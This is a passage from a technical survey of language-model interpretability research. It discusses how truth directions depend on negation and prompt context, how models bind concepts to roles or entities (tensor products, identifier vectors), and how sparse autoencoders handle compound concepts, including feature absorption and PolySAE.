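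Relative to model depth, the interaction dominates later in this model than in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions were already level at layer 12 of 32. Smaller models could resolve the dependence later, but one layer from one small model is not enough to tell. The study by Vicidomini, an independent researcher, covers 14 models, but its negation figures come only from this one.

Vicidomini also recovered $t_P$ without labelling which statements contained a negation. For each pair of statements, Vicidomini subtracted the activation for the false statement from that for the true one, then pooled the differences from affirmative and negated pairs and found the axis that accounts for most of their squared length. That axis had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$.

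The angle between $t_A$ and $t_N$ explains why. The differences cluster around these two directions, and the method ignores the sign of each difference. When the two directions are equally long and more than 90 degrees apart, the axis that best fits both is $t_A-t_N$, which is parallel to $t_P$. If they were less than 90 degrees apart, the method would return $t_G$ instead. The method therefore finds the interaction, $t_P$, only where it is larger than $t_G$, as in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

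### Beyond negation

Even where the truth direction no longer depends on negation, it can depend on other things, such as the prompt around the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple factual statements, the probes for the two versions were almost orthogonal. Dropping "Answer" while keeping the question gave probes closely aligned with those for the plain statements, so most of the difference depended on that final word. However, a low cosine between probes doesn't prove that the underlying concept directions differ, because a probe's weights need not point in the direction that activations shift when the concept changes.

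The truth direction also depends on the kind of judgement a statement requires. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple statements about cities also worked on negated statements and on pairs joined by "and", but it transferred poorly to counting sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the counting sentences reached an AUROC of about 0.82, so their truth was partly readable, but along a different direction. The counting sentences are also longer, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of length.

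Vicidomini found a similar limit when one direction had to cover varied material. On 45 pairs of common facts, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of two datasets, the single direction's AUROC was 0.638 and the probe's was 0.841. Vicidomini attributes most of this wider gap to differences between the truth directions for different kinds of fact.

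Language models may not represent "true" and "false" as opposite ends of one axis. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses invented names. Across 16 models, they found that truth and falsehood were not encoded symmetrically and that "neither" had its own signal.

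A difference in means can't show this asymmetry in a dataset with only true and false statements, because swapping the two groups reverses the vector. With a third group, one can compare the shift from "neither" to true with the shift from "neither" to false. These shifts point in exactly opposite directions only if the mean for "neither" lies on the line between the other two means. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore argue against assuming a single axis for truth. However, some of the signal for "neither" could come from the unfamiliar names.

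Most of the evidence on negation comes from short sentences built from a few templates. Bürger and colleagues, Schouten and Bloem, and Poulis and colleagues all use statements about the locations of cities. The evidence also covers only one pair of concepts, truth and negation, which are logically connected in a way that most pairs are not. The size of their interaction is therefore a poor guide to how strongly other pairs interact.

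## Binding concepts to the right entity

A conjunctive direction represents that two concepts are present together, but not how they are related. A direction for "green and square" that responds whenever a text contains both concepts will respond to both "a green square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a green circle". "The duck on the capybara" and "the capybara on the duck" pose the same problem. To distinguish such cases, a model has to bind each concept to an entity or a role.

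### A matrix for each role

Let $x$ be the vector for the animal on top and $y$ the vector for the animal underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a long-standing proposal, *matrix binding*, that multiplies each vector by its own fixed matrix before adding:

$$r = Ax + By.$$

The inner product $\langle r, Av_i\rangle$ then measures whether concept $i$ is on top, and $\langle r, Bv_i\rangle$ measures whether it is underneath.

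For example, let "duck" be $(1,0,0,0)$ and "capybara" $(0,1,0,0)$. Let $A$ leave vectors unchanged and let $B$ swap the first two coordinates with the last two. The duck on the capybara is then $(1,0,0,1)$, and the capybara on the duck is $(0,1,1,0)$. The reading for "duck on top" is 1 in the first scene and 0 in the second. Adding the two animal vectors without applying $A$ and $B$ would give $(1,1,0,0)$ for both scenes.

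The roles can share coordinates. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a space with thousands of dimensions, the vectors $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are nearly orthogonal, so the readings are approximately right. However, having two roles doubles the number of directions that can interfere with one another, and longer lists increase it further.

Writing $d$ for "duck" and $c$ for "capybara", the difference between the two scenes is

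$$(Ad+Bc)-(Ac+Bd)=(A-B)(d-c).$$

This difference between the scenes is also the interaction vector between which animal it is and which role it has. Changing a capybara into a duck shifts the activation by $A(d-c)$ if the animal is on top and by $B(d-c)$ if it is underneath, so the animal's direction is conditional on its role. If $A$ and $B$ were equal, the interaction would be zero and the two scenes would have the same activation. However, once each animal's vector has been multiplied by the matrix for its role, the results add.

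Attention heads do something similar. Each multiplies the information it copies by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the activation at another token. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that real heads have few dimensions, that their matrices may not be nearly orthogonal, and that the network also applies nonlinear steps. The resemblance makes matrix binding plausible, but it isn't evidence that a particular model uses it.

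### Tensor products of roles and fillers

Paul Smolensky's *tensor product representation*, from 1990, uses vectors for the roles as well. The contents of a structure are called fillers. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, one multiplies every coordinate of $f$ by every coordinate of $r$, which gives a matrix. The whole structure is the sum

$$E=\sum_i f_i r_i^\top.$$

Let "duck" be $(1,0)$, "capybara" $(0,1)$, "top" $(1,1)$ and "underneath" $(1,-1)$. The duck on the capybara is then

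$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column of $E$ is duck plus capybara, which is the same in both scenes. The second is duck minus capybara, which changes sign when the animals trade places. Multiplying $E$ by $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ recovers $(1,0)$, the vector for the animal on top. This step, called unbinding, is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

The matrix can be very large. With 4,000 coordinates for fillers and 4,000 for roles, it has 16 million entries. To compare tensor products with real activations, researchers therefore compress them with a linear map:

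$$h=W\,\text{vec}(E)+b,$$

where $\text{vec}(E)$ lists the entries of $E$ as one long vector. For any fixed role, the filler's contribution to $h$ is a fixed matrix times $f$, which is matrix binding. Conversely, any set of role matrices can be written in this form if the role vectors are independent. A good fit to this formula therefore can't show which of the two mechanisms a model uses.

### Replacing activations with role–filler sums

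In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to seven language models of up to 27 billion parameters. They studied the activation at the full stop after a list or sentence, because this is the first token whose activation can contain information about the whole text. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from this activation, then replaced the activation with the formula's approximation of it. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with the roles subject, verb and object, the decoder still made no errors.

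Sentences with more varied grammar made it possible to compare grammatical roles with roles based on a word's position. Positional roles, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked substantially better. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order.

As a control, the researchers gave every element the same role, which reduces the formula to an unordered list. This control did badly in small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters, but it did well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order doesn't matter. The formula can therefore fail, and it failed, as expected, on the tasks that depend on order.

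The decoder was new, so its success doesn't show that the language models themselves use this structure. In GPT-OSS-20b, the researchers also replaced the activations for each task's input, at every layer, with role–filler approximations. The model's behaviour remained largely unchanged on tasks covering arithmetic, logic, code and sentence rewriting. They also edited the bindings in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", changing the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

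The edits are the best evidence here that role–filler binding affects behaviour. They don't identify the exact roles, because the researchers chose these in advance and a richer set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. McCoy and colleagues also don't claim that a network computes tensor products to produce its activations.

### Probes built from the formula

Zhang and McCoy used the same formula to construct linear probes without training them as classifiers. They combined 77 occupations and 5 verbs into 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", and fitted the formula to a model's activations. To build a probe for role $j$, they then computed

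$$\text{scores}=F\,\hat{E}\,u_j.$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the role–filler matrix recovered from the activation by approximately inverting $W$, the vector $u_j$ unbinds role $j$, and each row of $F$ is the vector for one word. The word with the highest score is the prediction. Every step is linear, so together they make an ordinary linear probe.

The study covered three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The table gives accuracies for the embedding models, first for the ordinarily trained probe, then for the constructed one. Random guessing would identify a noun correctly about 1.3 percent of the time.

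| Embedding model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3% / 89.6% | 100% / 98.0% | 96.5% / 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8% / 100% | 100% / 99.8% | 99.9% / 99.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.9% / 99.7% | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 98.3% |

The constructed probes largely matched the trained ones in the language models too. They also tended to do badly where the trained probes did. One small recurrent network reversed every six-token test sequence correctly, but a trained probe identified the first token only 58.7 percent of the time, and the constructed probe 57.3 percent. A network can evidently use information that a linear probe recovers poorly.

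These accuracies don't show that the models combine roles and fillers systematically. The sentences use 82 different words, and the fitted filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions. With more dimensions than words, the formula can assign an unrelated vector to every word in every role. It could therefore fit equally well if the model represented each pairing as a separate concept, such as "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object".

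To address this problem, Zhang and McCoy also refitted the formula without any sentences that had one of seven particular nouns as subject or one of seven others as object, then predicted the embeddings of the omitted sentences. The formula explained 95.1 percent of the variance on average, compared with 97.3 percent for sentences without new pairings. Words in familiar roles account for part of the 95.1 percent, but a list of unrelated concepts could not predict the new pairings at all. This test used only embedding models. McCoy and colleagues also report that their approximations generalize to words in roles that were missing from the fit.

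The fit also estimates how closely a sum of word-in-role vectors approximates a sentence's representation. In the three language models, the formula explained 64 to 74 percent of the variance at the full stop in the final layer. Since the sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, the unexplained variance must come from interactions between the words or from an imperfect fit. Interactions therefore account for at most 26 to 36 percent of the variance. The true share could be well below that, because the fit is sensitive to details of the run. For the embedding models, the formula explained 90 to 94 percent in the main experiment but 96 to 99 percent on ordinary test sentences in the experiment with omitted pairings.

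Zhang and McCoy also tested the effect on the language models' answers. They replaced an activation with either a real one from a prompt with a different subject or one calculated from the formula. The effects of the two replacements had a correlation above 0.999 across layers and tokens. But the test changes only which noun is the subject, so it provides less evidence about binding than moving "clever" from one person to another.

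### Identifiers shared between tokens

A model can also spread a relation over several tokens. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds one *identifier vector* to the activations for "Alice" and "France" and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". For pair $k$, the activations at the name $e$ and the country $a$ are

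$$f_E(e)+b_E(k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose identifier matches his. Suppose the first pair, which includes France, has the identifier $(1,0)$, and the second pair, Bob and Thailand, has $(0,1)$. Bob's identifier then has an inner product of 0 with France's and 1 with Thailand's, so the answer is Bangkok. Swapping the countries' identifiers should change the answer to Paris.

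Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B. They estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's. They did the same for the names. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text.

| Change to the activations | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
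| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' identifiers swapped | 0% | 3% |
| Names' identifiers swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length added, countries | 98% | 100% |

The third and fourth rows are consistent with the model comparing identifiers, since either swap alone reverses the answers and doing both restores them. Changing the encoded positions of the tokens had little effect, so the identifier isn't just a token's position in the text.

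The vectors also transferred between tasks. On a task with three people and countries, vectors estimated on that same task gave 88 percent accuracy. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent, and those from a task with longer biographical descriptions gave 47 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent. The effect appeared in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families and grew stronger with size. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism.

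At each token, the model adds the identifier to the vector for the name or country. It then relates the name to the country by comparing identifiers across tokens. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads make this comparison, which is plausible because an attention score multiplies features of two activations. A search for interaction vectors at a single token could therefore find nothing even when the model has correctly recorded who lives where.

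*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a related design but intervenes at the question instead. Each text has two entity-attribute pairs and a query about one entity. The researchers average the activations at the query over many prompts about the first entity, and do the same for the second. They then subtract one average and add the other, and count how often the model gives the other entity's attribute. They estimate the averages on half of the entities and test on the rest, so a successful swap can't depend on the averages having included the tested names.

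### Longer lists

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups, a harder case than two or three pairs, and compared three ways of finding the answer. A positional mechanism finds the group by its place in the list, a lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the name in the question, and a reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

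Their experiment uses two texts for which these mechanisms predict different answers:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The researchers ran the model on both texts and copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the original run. The model should then answer "jam" if this activation encodes "second group", "ale" if it encodes "Ann", and "pie" if it points to "pie". A simpler explanation for "pie" is that the model had already chosen its answer before the researchers copied the activation, so they ran a separate experiment to rule this out.

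With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answers at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of them in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, as if that position were encoded only imprecisely. The other two mechanisms had more influence in the middle of the list. A model combining all three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95 percent agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a consistent pattern across nine language models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

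This limits what we can conclude from the identifier experiments. Identifiers that number the pairs would be consistent with the positional mechanism, which works well for two or three groups. In longer lists, models also rely on the words themselves. The evidence that language models use such links is strong, because when researchers changed the activations, the answers changed accordingly. But most of this evidence comes from short, repetitive texts.

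### Several vectors for one concept

Binding could complicate the search for concept directions. Wattenberg and Viégas consider an activation

$$z=x+Ay,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are sparse sums of the same $m$ concept vectors. If $A$ is a random rotation, the vectors $Av_i$ are nearly orthogonal to the originals. The activation is therefore a sparse sum of $2m$ directions, and a good SAE would find all of them:

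$$v_1,\ldots,v_m,\;Av_1,\ldots,Av_m.$$

But $v_i$ and $Av_i$ represent the same concept in different roles. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates *echo features*. With 1,000 concepts and three roles, an SAE could return 3,000 latents with no indication of which ones represent the same concept.

If a model uses a tensor product to bind two sums of concepts directly and then compresses the result, every ordered pair of concepts can have its own direction, so 1,000 concepts could produce a million directions. Many of these combinations would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which might not occur often enough even if "inspiring" and "architecture" do. PolySAE, a variant of the SAE, uses the tensor-product idea to represent combinations more compactly.

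They suggest looking for one linear transformation that maps many features onto their duplicates. Zhang and McCoy's test with omitted pairings comes close to this. Their formula could predict a noun's contribution as a subject even when the noun had appeared as an object but never as a subject during fitting. The noun's contributions as subject and as object must also differ, or no probe could reliably tell the subject from the object. These results support the idea that embedding models have role-dependent copies of nouns. They don't show that SAEs trained on ordinary text recover such copies, because Zhang and McCoy specified the roles themselves.

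The second predicted problem is that some relational information has no readable meaning of its own. An identifier only means "the same as the other token with this identifier". Wattenberg and Viégas warn that identifiers might be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as they differ within a text. Probes and SAEs would then have no consistent signal to learn.

Feng and Steinhardt's results are more encouraging. Their vectors, averaged over hundreds of texts, worked in new texts. Averaging would have erased random identifiers, so the identifiers must be fairly consistent, at least in short lists. A researcher might interpret them as "first pair" and "second pair". But neither label contains the fact that Alice lives in Paris. To find that, the researcher would have to compare the tokens for Alice and Paris.

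### Why a good predictor can be a poor steering vector

Echo features could also explain why the best vector for predicting a behaviour sometimes differs from the best one for changing it. In Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token to each activation:

$$t_i'=t_i+At_{i-1}.$$

If $v$ is the direction for toxic content, $v$ indicates that the current word is toxic, and $Av$ indicates that the previous word was toxic. Two probes could both predict well but use different directions. One trained on many tokens might use $v+Av$, while one trained only on the last token of each prompt might use $Av$ alone, if that token is always a harmless word such as "the".

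Suppose the model's tendency to continue with a toxic word rises by 3 for each unit of $v$ and by 1 for each unit of $Av$, and the two directions are orthogonal. Subtracting one unit of the probe's vector, $Av$, lowers this tendency by 1. Subtracting one unit of $v$ lowers it by 3, even though $v$ never varied at the last token and so was useless for prediction there. The vector of length one that lowers the tendency most when subtracted is about $0.95\,v+0.32\,Av$. Subtracting it lowers the tendency by 3.16, and its cosine with the probe's vector is only 0.32.

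Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies that found different vectors for prediction and steering, but call their own explanation speculative. A probe may instead have learned something that merely accompanies toxicity in its training texts, and steering vectors vary with context for other reasons too. The echo explanation predicts, more specifically, that a combination of $v$ and $Av$ should steer better than either vector alone, and that the same matrix $A$ should connect the corresponding pairs of vectors for other concepts.

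## Conjunctions in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation by adding fixed vectors:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $b$ is a constant. No term in this sum depends on two latents at once, which makes compound concepts awkward to represent.

In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) use "Starbucks" to illustrate the problem. An SAE can give the company its own latent, but then nothing in the list of active latents connects it to "star" or "coffee". Or the SAE can reconstruct the activation from a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent, but then the list is the same as for a sentence about a film star drinking coffee.

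### Why a compound gets its own latent

In the earlier worked example, A shifts the activation by $(2,0,0)$, B shifts it by $(0,2,0)$, and the interaction vector is $(0,0,1)$. A text with both concepts is therefore at $(2,2,1)$. If every decoder direction has length one, an SAE has three ways to rebuild this point:

| Latents used | Number active | Sum of strengths | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
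| A and B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A, B and one for the interaction | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| One for the compound | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Training penalises reconstruction error and limits either the number of active latents or the sum of their strengths. The compound latent does best on all three measures.

The single compound latent is still favored if we remove the interaction. The point is then $(2,2,0)$, which A and B reconstruct perfectly with a total strength of 4, while the compound latent needs a strength of only 2.83. A latent for "Starbucks" is therefore weak evidence that activations contain a conjunctive direction for "star" and "coffee". The dictionary has a limited size, so the compound also has to be common enough to justify a place in it.

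The encoder can detect the compound even when the concepts simply add, because each latent works like the ReLU neuron that computes AND.

### Splitting and absorption

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes each latent by the set of inputs on which it is active. In *feature splitting*, a broad latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, a latent for animals might split into latents for mammals, birds and fish. The narrower latents' sets together roughly cover the broad latent's set, and they overlap little, since heavy overlap would make many latents active at once.

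*Feature absorption* can occur when one concept is a special case of another. For example, every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so a latent for an initial "s" should be active on "stone". When absorption occurs, that latent is inactive on some of these words, and a more specific latent is active instead.

A small example shows why training can favour this. Suppose an initial "s" shifts the activation by $(1,0)$ and an initial "st" adds a further $(0,1)$. "Sun" is then at $(1,0)$ and "stone" at $(1,1)$. With one latent for each shift, the SAE needs both active to rebuild "stone". If the "st" latent instead has the diagonal direction $(1,1)$, which already includes the shift for "s", it can rebuild "stone" alone. The "s" latent then has to stay off for "stone". Its encoder can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "stone".

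Both dictionaries rebuild the two words perfectly, but the second uses fewer latents. A researcher who relied on its "s" latent would wrongly conclude that "stone" doesn't start with "s", even though the activation contains the full shift for "s".

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption with a task about the first letters of words. Zhang and colleagues revisited this task with 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and 168,964 tokens. In an SAE with about 4,000 latents, of which 40 could be active at once, the latent that best matched "s" missed 682 tokens that start with that letter. A latent for the fragment "st" accounted for 306 of these misses.

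Unlike in the simple example, the "st" latent was also active on "estanding", so it didn't represent a subset of the words starting with "s". More generally, for 99.99 percent of absorbing latents, the words that activated the latent were neither a subset nor a superset of those that activated the latent it displaced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overlapping concepts can cause absorption even without a hierarchy.

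The mechanism was also different. This kind of SAE, a Top-K SAE, keeps only the highest-scoring latents for each token. The general latent still had a positive score on most of the tokens it missed, but too many other latents scored higher.

Absorption also depends on sparsity. As the number of latents active at once in the SAEs increased, the probability that a general latent was active alongside a more specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. However, latents in the least sparse SAEs covered several unrelated concepts. Allowing more active latents can therefore reduce absorption but also make each latent harder to interpret.

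### Conjunctions spread over several latents

A compound doesn't have to have its own latent. It can also correspond to two or more latents being active together.

Zhang and colleagues work out when latents in a ReLU SAE can separate a concept from other examples. A single latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if all other examples lie on the other side. Several latents are all active only where their regions overlap. For a finite set of examples, some group of latents can pick out a concept if and only if no other example lies in the smallest convex region containing all examples of the concept.

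When the representations of concepts A and B add exactly, no single linear probe can read their XOR, but two latents can represent it jointly. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when A and B, respectively, are present and 0 otherwise. If one latent is active when $a+b$ is above 0.5 and another when it is below 1.5, both are active only when exactly one concept is present. The theorem shows that suitable latents exist, but training might not find them.

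In the Gemma SAEs, Zhang and colleagues searched for simple rules describing the tokens that activated both latents in a pair. They found a good rule for 31 percent of these overlaps, but for only 1 to 4 percent of the sets of tokens that activated one latent and not the other. A latent for ancient names and one for outdated words overlapped on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Other overlaps had no apparent meaning. No single latent matched the conjunction "starts with a space and has a capital letter", and the best match was an overlap of two latents. Someone who inspected latents one at a time would miss such conjunctions.

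### PolySAE

PolySAE represents combinations explicitly by adding products of latent strengths to the decoder:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i a_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}z_i z_j b_{ij}+\lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k}z_i z_j z_k\,g_{ijk}.$$

Here $a_i$, $b_{ij}$ and $g_{ijk}$ are the vectors for a single latent, a pair and a triple. The learned numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ scale the product terms, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE. The product $z_i z_j$ is nonzero only when both latents are active, so it acts as a graded AND.

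Koromilas and colleagues left the encoder unchanged. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates for each latent, applies ReLU, and keeps only a few latents. Researchers can therefore still associate each latent with a direction in activation space.

Learning a separate vector for every pair would be impractical. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, and in GPT-2 Small each pair's vector would have 768 coordinates, for a total of about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE avoids this with a low-rank factorization, in which all pairs share a small number of *modes*:

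1. Each latent $i$ has a weight $u_{ir}$ for each mode $r$. The decoder computes the weighted sum $p_r=\sum_i z_i u_{ir}$.
2. It squares $p_r$ for the pair terms and cubes it for the triple terms.
3. It multiplies each result by an output vector for that mode and adds these vectors to the reconstruction.

Squaring produces the pairwise products:

$$p_r^2=\sum_i u_{ir}^2 z_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}u_{ir}u_{jr}\,z_i z_j.$$

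Suppose "star" has weight 0.5 and "coffee" has weight 0.6 in one mode, and each latent has strength 1 when active. The squared sum is 0.25 for "star" alone, 0.36 for "coffee" alone and 1.21 for both. Subtracting the two individual values from the joint value leaves $1.21-0.25-0.36=0.60$. If the mode's output vector is $c_r$, the pair term adds an interaction of $0.60\,\lambda_2 c_r$ to the reconstruction.

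The contribution of "star" now depends on whether "coffee" is active, so the decoder gives "star" two conditional directions. A latent's contribution is also nonlinear in its own strength, because of the terms in $z_i^2$ and $z_i^3$.

The GPT-2 version uses 64 modes for the pair terms and 64 for the triples, which increases the parameter count by about 3 percent. The single-latent vectors use the same weights $u_{ir}$, but with all 768 modes. A constraint on the weights keeps the modes distinct. Sharing modes also restricts the interactions. If "tea" and "coffee" have the same weights, the two latents must interact with "star" in the same way, whatever the activations look like.

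### What PolySAE improved

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and a target of 64 active at a time. The main test was classification on six datasets, on topics from occupations to programming languages. For each class, a probe used only the latent whose average strength differed most between texts inside and outside the class. The table shows F1 scores (a measure of classification performance, with a maximum of 100) averaged over the datasets and the three sparsity methods.

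| Language model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 |

When probes could use only one latent, PolySAE scored about 8 points higher than ordinary SAEs on average, and it did better in all 12 combinations of model and sparsity method. The gain was smallest in Gemma-2-2B, the largest and most recent model tested. When the probes could use five latents, PolySAE's average advantage fell to about 5.5 points, calculated from the reported scores. Part of the gain therefore comes from putting into one latent information that an ordinary SAE spreads over several.

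The Wasserstein distance between different classes' distributions of latent strength was also about 2 to 10 times larger with PolySAE. This distance measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. But doubling all the latents' strengths would double the distance, so a larger distance does not by itself mean that the classes are easier to tell apart.

### Does the model use these interactions?

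The probing scores are only indirect evidence about interactions, because the probes use the strengths of individual latents, not the product terms. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products account for variation between contexts, which leaves the individual latents more focused. This is plausible, but their ablation of the design compares only decoders that include product terms, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the products and how much from the shared weights.

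Reconstruction error should be a more direct test of whether activations contain interactions that an ordinary SAE misses. PolySAE can reproduce any ordinary SAE by setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero, so with ideal training its error should be no higher. But its error was higher in 7 of the 12 settings, equal in 2 and lower in 3. The differences were small, and replacing the language model's activations with either reconstruction preserved the model's predictions about equally well. These results don't show that product terms are needed to fit the activations. Ordinary SAEs may already use compound latents to represent the important interactions.

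Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the learned interactions merely reflect which latents are often active together. They measured the strength of each pair's interaction from the decoder weights and counted how often the two latents were active on the same token. The correlation between interaction strength and this count was 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, the correlation between the same kind of count and the covariance of the latents' strengths was 0.82.

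Comparing these two correlations is unfair because covariance is computed from the activations, while interaction strength is computed from the weights alone. Covariance increases when latents are active together, so it should correlate with co-occurrence. A fairer comparison would use a measure based on the ordinary SAE's weights, such as the overlap between two decoder directions. The low correlation is evidence that PolySAE's interaction weights don't just reflect co-occurrence statistics, but random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero.

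Many of the interactions looked meaningful. The "star" and "coffee" latents were both active on "Starbucks", where an ordinary SAE had a latent for companies such as Apple and Google. Three latents, for the ending "-ing", stock markets and investment, were active together on "Investing.com". To check this on a larger scale, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how well example texts matched the composite concept implied by two latents. Of 70,000 pairs with a non-negligible interaction, 8,550, or 12 percent, scored above 0.9. But both latents were active in these texts, so the texts could match a composite of the two concepts even if the interaction term contributed nothing useful. Scores for pairs with negligible interactions would help to show whether the interaction term mattered.

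The steering test comes closest to measuring the language model's own behavior. For 27 compound concepts, the researchers added the decoder directions of two latents to GPT-2 Small's activations at layer 8. They used 12 prompts per concept and measured how highly the model ranked a target word among possible next tokens. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in 3. Averaged by concept, they did better than an ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27. For example, on a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" produced "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", which is also a Canadian oil pipeline.

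However, the steering vector was $a_i+a_j$, the sum of the two single-latent directions, without the interaction vector $b_{ij}$. The result therefore shows that PolySAE's individual directions are useful for steering. If anything, it shows that the model can form a compound concept from this sum, with later layers supplying any interaction needed. The researchers also chose the concepts from their examples of good PolySAE interactions, which may have favoured PolySAE.

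One could test the interaction itself by subtracting only $b_{ij}$, suitably scaled, when both latents are active, and checking whether this changes the output more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. Until someone does this, PolySAE is better evidence about how to train useful latents than about how language models combine concepts.

### Products of coordinates

Dooms and Gauderis proposed a related method, the *bilinear autoencoder*, in 2025. According to Koromilas and colleagues, the main difference is that a bilinear autoencoder models interactions between pairs of coordinates of the input activation, while PolySAE models interactions between the latents it has already extracted.

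Products of coordinates can represent features that no weighted sum of coordinates can. For instance, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is constant on a circle around the origin, so it can indicate that an activation lies on the circle without specifying where. However, individual coordinates usually have no clear meaning, so a product of two of them is harder to interpret than a product of "star" and "coffee". PolySAE also includes triple products and keeps the simple link between each latent and a direction.

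### When adding an adjective removes latents

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested, on artificial data and on language models, whether an SAE's active latents work like a list of concepts. If they did, adding a compatible concept would add latents without removing any. For example, "yellow shovel" would activate the latents for "shovel" as well as some for "yellow".

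Their toy model had known features with nearly orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature was present with a probability of 0.2, and the activation was the exact sum of the features present. The researchers trained SAEs on these activations, then compared the latents active when two features were both present with the combined set of latents active for each feature alone. The two sets mostly agreed, with overlap scores typically between 0.8 and 1. In narrow SAEs, some latents from the combined set were inactive when both features were present, but few new ones became active.

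The result held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, as long as the SAE was wide enough. With 5,000 features, the SAE could have fewer latents than features. So sparse training doesn't always make latents disappear when features combine. But the toy features occurred independently and none was nested inside another, which removes the main reasons an SAE would learn compound latents or show absorption.

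For the language models, Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun. They put each phrase in the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active at the noun. About 20 to 60 percent of the latents active for the bare noun became inactive, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but the trends were similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Top-K SAEs have to lose latents in this test, because they can't activate a new latent without dropping another, but other types of SAE lost them too.

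Bolik and colleagues think absorption is an incomplete explanation for the losses. A latent for "yellow shovel" could replace the one for "shovel", but they saw the same pattern in Matryoshka SAEs, which use a training method designed to reduce absorption. They also argue that overlap between latent directions is too small to explain the losses by itself.

Part of the instability comes from treating latents as either on or off. Among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80 percent had scores near zero at the noun before the SAE applied its threshold, and few had strongly negative scores. A latent that falls from just above its threshold to just below it counts as lost even though its strength barely changed. We would also expect some losses even if the SAE identified the active features correctly. For example, a latent that represents "the previous word is 'a'" should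 switch off when "yellow" comes before the noun.

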